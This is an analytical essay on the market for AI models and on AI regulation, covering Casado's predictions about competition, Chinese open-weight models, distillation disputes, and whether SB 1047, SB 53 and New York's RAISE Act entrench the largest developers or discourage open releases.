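By revenue, Casado wins the bet, because no company held 80% of the market. Anthropic was taking in $30 billion a year, so any rival would have needed at least $120 billion to reach that share, and none was close. OpenAI's revenue was far too large for Anthropic to hold 80% either. But Casado had made the bet easy to win. He had predicted "massive massive fragmentation", and the market looks more like Labenz's forecast of fewer and fewer companies competing at the top. In June 2026, Lambert and Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* described Anthropic and OpenAI as a "duopoly". Casado had already moved toward this view. One chapter of his July 2025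 interview with 20VC is titled "The Oligopoly Is Coming—Just Like Cloud".

A market with two or three strong closed companies may be competitive even if no open model wins much of it. On 1 September 2026 the top four models on the index that Mozilla used were all closed, and the next four were open. Open models rank higher by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace in which a16z invested. In August they were eight of its top ten models by volume of text. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service for comparing models, often to save money, and its figures don't include companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

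Open models can affect people who never use them, because a closed company can't let its prices rise too far above those of a much cheaper rival that is four months behind. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes the leading labs as having to sprint to stay a few steps ahead of labs that give their models away.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

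Most of those free rivals are Chinese, and people often cite a figure from Casado to show this. In August 2025 he told The Economist that when entrepreneurs came to a16z using open models, there was about an 80% chance the models were Chinese. Some readers took him to mean 80% of all startups. According to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, he later explained that he meant 80% of the 20–30% of new applicants that used open models. That is 16–24% of the startups pitching to one venture firm.

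By April 2026 the number had grown. In a policy paper that Casado didn't write, a16z stated that among developers building with open-source tools, "80% are using Chinese open source tools". The earlier number covered only startups seeking money from a16z.

Chinese developers have a large lead in open models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis which found that 63% of new fine-tuned models started from a Chinese one. That figure is better evidence of the lead and a better measure of what developers generally use.

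Casado's correction also weakens the access argument. If 20–30% of the startups he saw used open models, then 70–80% didn't. Young companies are supposed to need open weights most, yet most of these seem to have managed by buying access to closed models. Open weights clearly matter a great deal to some startups, including some of his own, but founders didn't yet need them to start an AI company.

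### Casado on China

In his 2023 Senate statement, Casado wrote that America held "a distinct edge" over China and might lose it through "overbearing regulations". By July 2025 he was worried because America had already lost its lead in open models. According to *a16z's Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), an automated summary of his 20VC interview, he described open-source AI as dangerous because China was better at exploiting it.

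Casado did not treat that as a reason to restrict open models, although on its own it sounds like one. According to the summary, he wanted America to "be funding this stuff like crazy", to bring in the national laboratories and universities, and to make AI "a national priority just like China does". He wanted both open and closed work. His colleague Anjney Midha said in October that the race in open models was "not looking great for the United States and its allies", as Fortune (2025) reported.

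Then, on 20 July 2026, with Washington discussing restrictions on Chinese models, Casado objected online to "conflating the Chinese AI situation with Open Source".

These policy positions are fairly consistent, since Casado wants America to beat China by building more and opposes rules that would make building harder. The 2023 statement was less successful as a forecast, because China took the lead in open models even though Congress had passed no licensing law and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047. His firm argues that the threat of regulation was enough to deter American developers.

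The 2026 objection is right in principle, since a company's nationality and its way of releasing models are separate matters, but in practice they are hard to separate. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten that August were Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would have removed most of the open models its customers used. Casado himself treated Chinese success with open models as a security problem in 2025. He can reasonably say that the answer is to compete, but he has little ground to object when others connect the two subjects.

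A Chinese model running on an American company's own machines needn't send anything to China, as Lambert and Xu point out. Beijing also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. But the developer could keep its next release closed or change the licence, and a startup that relies on getting a better free model every few months would then be stuck.

### Washington decides against a ban

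*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, but officials considered the idea again after Kimi K3 appeared in July. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), blacklisting would in effect have blocked Americans from using the listed labs' technology without a licence. Officials also considered limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it.

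Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argued that restrictions would make it harder for American researchers to examine the models, which would remain available to everyone else. It predicted that startups would be hurt most because they would have to buy from a handful of closed suppliers. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, thought that the leading American labs would be fine and that the United States needed open models of its own.

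The industry letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July. Its first version had 25 signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft and Mozilla. The letter made the access argument almost exactly as Casado does, and asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power. A later version on Microsoft's website had far more signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic signed neither version. Because OpenAI signed, it is hard to describe the dispute as one between open and closed companies.

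The supporters of open models largely won. In early August Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models would exempt open ones. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. But the administration didn't do much to promote open models. Later that month it published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that open-weight AI wasn't on it.

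By mid-October there was still no blacklisting and no general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response of procurement limits, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation.

### Distillation becomes an accusation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The agencies presented this as an offence against American companies. Two years earlier, Casado had described the same mechanism as a reason to expect competition, saying that followers "can literally use you to catch up to you".

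The two descriptions are compatible. Casado was explaining how the market worked, and he didn't say every method of copying was fair. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The July letter his firm signed calls distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and asks for targeted measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The distinction is sensible but will be hard to apply, because a developer collecting training data and an ordinary heavy user may send very similar requests.

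Sources disagree about how much the copying matters. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, much of the access American startups have depends on a practice that American labs are trying to stop.

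Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, which is valuable training material. Lambert and Xu had already complained in June that Anthropic was weakening its best model when customers used it to improve somebody else's, and called this monopolistic. Casado's theory implies that if such defences work, followers will have to pay for more of their own progress and the four-month lag should grow.

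## Would rules on developers entrench the largest companies?

Anthropic can slow its competitors by guarding its models' outputs. Casado worries more that governments will slow the leading companies' competitors by writing safety rules that only the leaders can afford to follow. This is the regulatory capture argument, which holds that rules meant to protect the public end up serving established firms.

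The argument that rules would entrench the largest companies starts from the fact that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to write a safety plan, test its model and pay an auditor whether it has fifty customers or fifty million. Suppose this costs $2 million. That is 0.2% of a $1 billion model budget, but 40% of a $5 million one. The larger company gives the work to lawyers it already employs, while the smaller one gives up or never starts, leaving the larger company with one less competitor.

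Liability is a further problem for open-weight developers because they can't cut off a customer who misuses a model. If the law holds them liable for what strangers do with it, their only sure protection is not to publish it. They also earn nothing from most copies, so they have little revenue to offset the risk. Casado told The Cognitive Revolution that general liability for misuse would be "the biggest chill on software we've ever imposed".

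Both arguments are sound in principle, but how far they apply to an actual law depends on who it covers and what it holds them responsible for.

### Casado's campaign against SB 1047

Casado's main target was California's SB 1047. After the governor vetoed it in September 2024, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng thanked the bill's opponents in a published letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024). He named Casado first, for having "organized significant community efforts". He also thanked Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Garry Tan, who had organised the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill.

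Casado agreed that he had played a large part. He told a conference that December that as a venture capitalist he had a bias and should not lead the debate, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Brice reports that Casado considered SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills then in circulation because it made developers liable. He was less absolute about developer liability than he had been in June, saying it was "maybe" worth trying for AI but would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

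### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Much of the public argument makes sense only if one knows which version people were discussing. The two most useful versions are the 3 July text, which Casado's firm attacked, and the final text, which both houses passed at the end of August.

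The California Legislature's 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (FLOP) and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations also created a new covered model.

The developer of a covered model had duties at each stage:

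- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
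- Afterwards, it had to report to the state every year, hire outside auditors, and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours.

California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Developers did not need a licence or anyone's permission to train or release a model.

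### A startup fine-tunes a covered model

Suppose that computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. A company spends $200 million on 2×10^26 operations, which makes its model a covered model, and publishes the weights. A startup then spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to answer questions from dental patients. This takes 5×10^22 operations, one six-hundredth of the fine-tuning threshold.

| | July text | Final text |
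|---|---|---|
| Standard the company must meet | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Company's yearly report | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Company's outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Company's first penalty | Up to $20 million, even if nobody is hurt | Up to $20 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
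| Startup's duties as a developer | None | None |

The startup has no duties because they fall on a "developer", which both versions define as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold.

The July text might have been a problem for a more ambitious startup. At the price above, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, which few startups could spend on fine-tuning. But if computing became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $3 million and still make the startup count as a developer. The version the California Legislature passed in August fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

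The company's position is harder because in both versions it had to guard against critical harm from other people's modified copies as well as from its own model. If a criminal fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals and attacked a power grid, a court could ask whether the company should have foreseen this before it published the weights. The final text limited the question to harms that the model had caused or "materially enabled".

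The final text also contains what looks like a drafting error. Its definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned below the 3×10^25 threshold at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Taken literally, this definition excludes the startup's $50,000 copy. The company would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning in its tests, so the error would probably have mattered only in legal disputes after a disaster.

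### The letters from Wiener and a16z

On 1 July Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) to complain about what they had been telling founders. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) insisted that the bill did not affect startups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Casado did not sign the letter, but much of it overlaps with his objections.

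Ramaswamy wrote that early-stage AI startups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training, citing the fact that many had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's test was the computing cost of one model, and a startup that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and usually trains more than one model. Wiener was mostly right here, though he was wrong that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, because the July text had no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

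The a16z letter then uses the wrong threshold. To show how quickly the law would spread, it lists "at least three existing models" above 3×10^25: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. Those figures are for the models' original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. The 3×10^25 threshold applied only to the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The letter does not name any model above 10^26.

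Ramaswamy had a better argument about the future. He cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take a developer from 3×10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months. The $100 million test would have exempted developers who reached 10^26 for less, and the state could not lower it without a new law. But Ramaswamy was right to object that the July text let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, reset the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, with no minimum cost.

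Casado was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill called the modified copy a derivative, but making a derivative did not make someone a developer. The dental startup, the kind of company he had in mind, had no obligations under the bill.

Ramaswamy read the shutdown duty in the July text more accurately than Wiener did. Wiener wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. The text limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on the covered model itself. Because the text also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, a judge would probably have reached Wiener's reading, but the wording left room for doubt. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, repeated on 11 August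 that nobody would have to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. The final text applied the words "controlled by a developer" to both the covered model and its derivatives.

Ramaswamy's comparison of shutdown switches to security backdoors was weak, because a developer can stop a model on its own servers by turning them off, without hiding anything in the weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

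Wiener also claimed that the bill offered protections for open source. It gave the open-source community a seat on a supervisory board and created a committee that could recommend tax credits. But Ramaswamy was right that it did not exempt open models from anything, and that it favoured closed models in one important case. If a model had a dangerous ability, a closed developer could argue that monitoring and refusals kept the risk reasonable. An open developer could rarely make that argument, because neither safeguard survives the release of the weights. The bill would have made it very hard to publish a dangerous open model, though it did not ban open models. Wiener wanted dangerous models of any kind to be this hard to release, and he should have said so.

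He also understated the new liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But the July text allowed civil penalties for violations from 2026, even if they caused no harm.

### Critics who shared the bill's aims

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener six days after a16z did. They supported the bill's goals and welcomed its plan for a public computing cluster, so they are harder to dismiss as investors protecting their holdings.

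They complained that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. They doubted that any developer could find tests good enough to show that every derivative was safe, and compared the requirement to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would write a ransom note with it. They wanted clearer limits on the Frontier Model Division's power to reset the thresholds. They also noted that the bill's definition of an open-source model left out the many open models whose licences forbid certain uses.

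Wiener's August amendments dealt with much of this. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Besides adding the $10 million minimum, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. The final text also removed the disputed definition of open source and exempted safety protocols from public-records requests, an issue a16z had asked about. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives, so the three organisations did not get the change that mattered most to open models.

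By the end of August, the capture argument was therefore weak for small companies. The bill exempted them by design, and the most plausible way it could have covered them by accident was gone. The argument was stronger for companies just above the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, $2 million would be 2% of a $100 million budget, compared with 0.2% for the billion-dollar company. That is a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to determine which companies survive.

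Ramaswamy himself wrote that Wiener's bill had met resistance from "nearly every major developer and investor". A company can dislike a rule even if the rule would hurt its rivals more, so the resistance does not disprove the argument, but it makes deliberate capture unlikely.

### Newsom's veto and the trouble with thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open source or regulatory capture. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he argued, so the bill could give the public false confidence. He added that it ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

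This is close to what Casado had told Labenz in June, that there is "no correlation between danger and compute". He was exaggerating, since models trained with more computing power can generally do more, including harmful things. But the relationship is loose. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro much better at hacking than K3 mainly by changing the later stages of training.

Wiener had defended the threshold as a way to spare developers whose models were known to be harmless. It can serve that purpose even if some models above it are harmless too, but not if some below it are dangerous, as Newsom feared. The obvious remedy is to test smaller models as well, which would extend the rules to the startups that Casado wants to protect. Casado avoids this conflict because he opposes special duties on developers of any size. Newsom still faced it, since he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major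 catastrophe" and must adopt safety protocols.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It kept the 10^26 threshold, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

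SB 53 applies to open-weight models, but it burdens their developers much less than SB 1047 would have. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to prevent harm from other people's copies. It does require them to publish a plan and report incidents, which an open developer can do about as easily as a closed one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the signed law closely follows SB 53, including its $500 million revenue test and its lack of a general exemption for open weights. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and was due to take effect in January 2027.

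Casado's argument has little force against laws with a revenue test, such as SB 53, because the test puts the cost of compliance on the largest developers and spares nearly everyone else. Support for SB 53 from Anthropic, a leading closed developer, may raise suspicions of regulatory capture, but Anthropic is among the companies that bear this cost.

### Did regulation stop American companies publishing weights?

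Large American companies kept publishing model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, while both bills were pending, and Nvidia continued its Nemotron series. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect.

These releases show that the laws did not end open publication, but they are a poor test of the laws' effect on frontier models. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's model card. If each chip ran without interruption at roughly 10^15 operations a second, that comes to about 7.6×10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, The Rundown AI reported. American companies have mostly kept their best models closed, and a16z blames the threat of regulation for this retreat.

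Some evidence supports that view. Dawn Song, the Berkeley researcher who appeared with Casado in December 2024, counted 120 federal proposals on AI in a year and another 600 in the states, according to Brice. A developer planning a release could not know which of them would pass. Ramaswamy's letter also cites Meta's decision in July 2024 to withhold a Llama model from the European Union. Regulation did keep an open model out of a market in that case, but Meta's dispute was reportedly about privacy law and training data, and had little to do with safety testing.

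The timing of Meta's decisions does not fit well with the claim that the threat of regulation in the United States discourages open releases. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, in July 2024, at the height of the fight over SB 1047. It became more cautious in 2025, after Newsom had vetoed the bill and President Trump had revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. Llama 4 had also had a disappointing reception that spring.

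Commercial motives explain the pattern better. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both gain when more people run free models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and if they published their best weights, any hosting company could undercut them. OpenAI gave away a model weaker than the ones it sells, and Anthropic has not published Claude's weights. All four companies face the same state laws, so those laws can't explain why they behave differently. Fear of regulation may still have decided some close cases, especially in 2024, but Ramaswamy's letter names no model that a developer withheld from Americans because of it.
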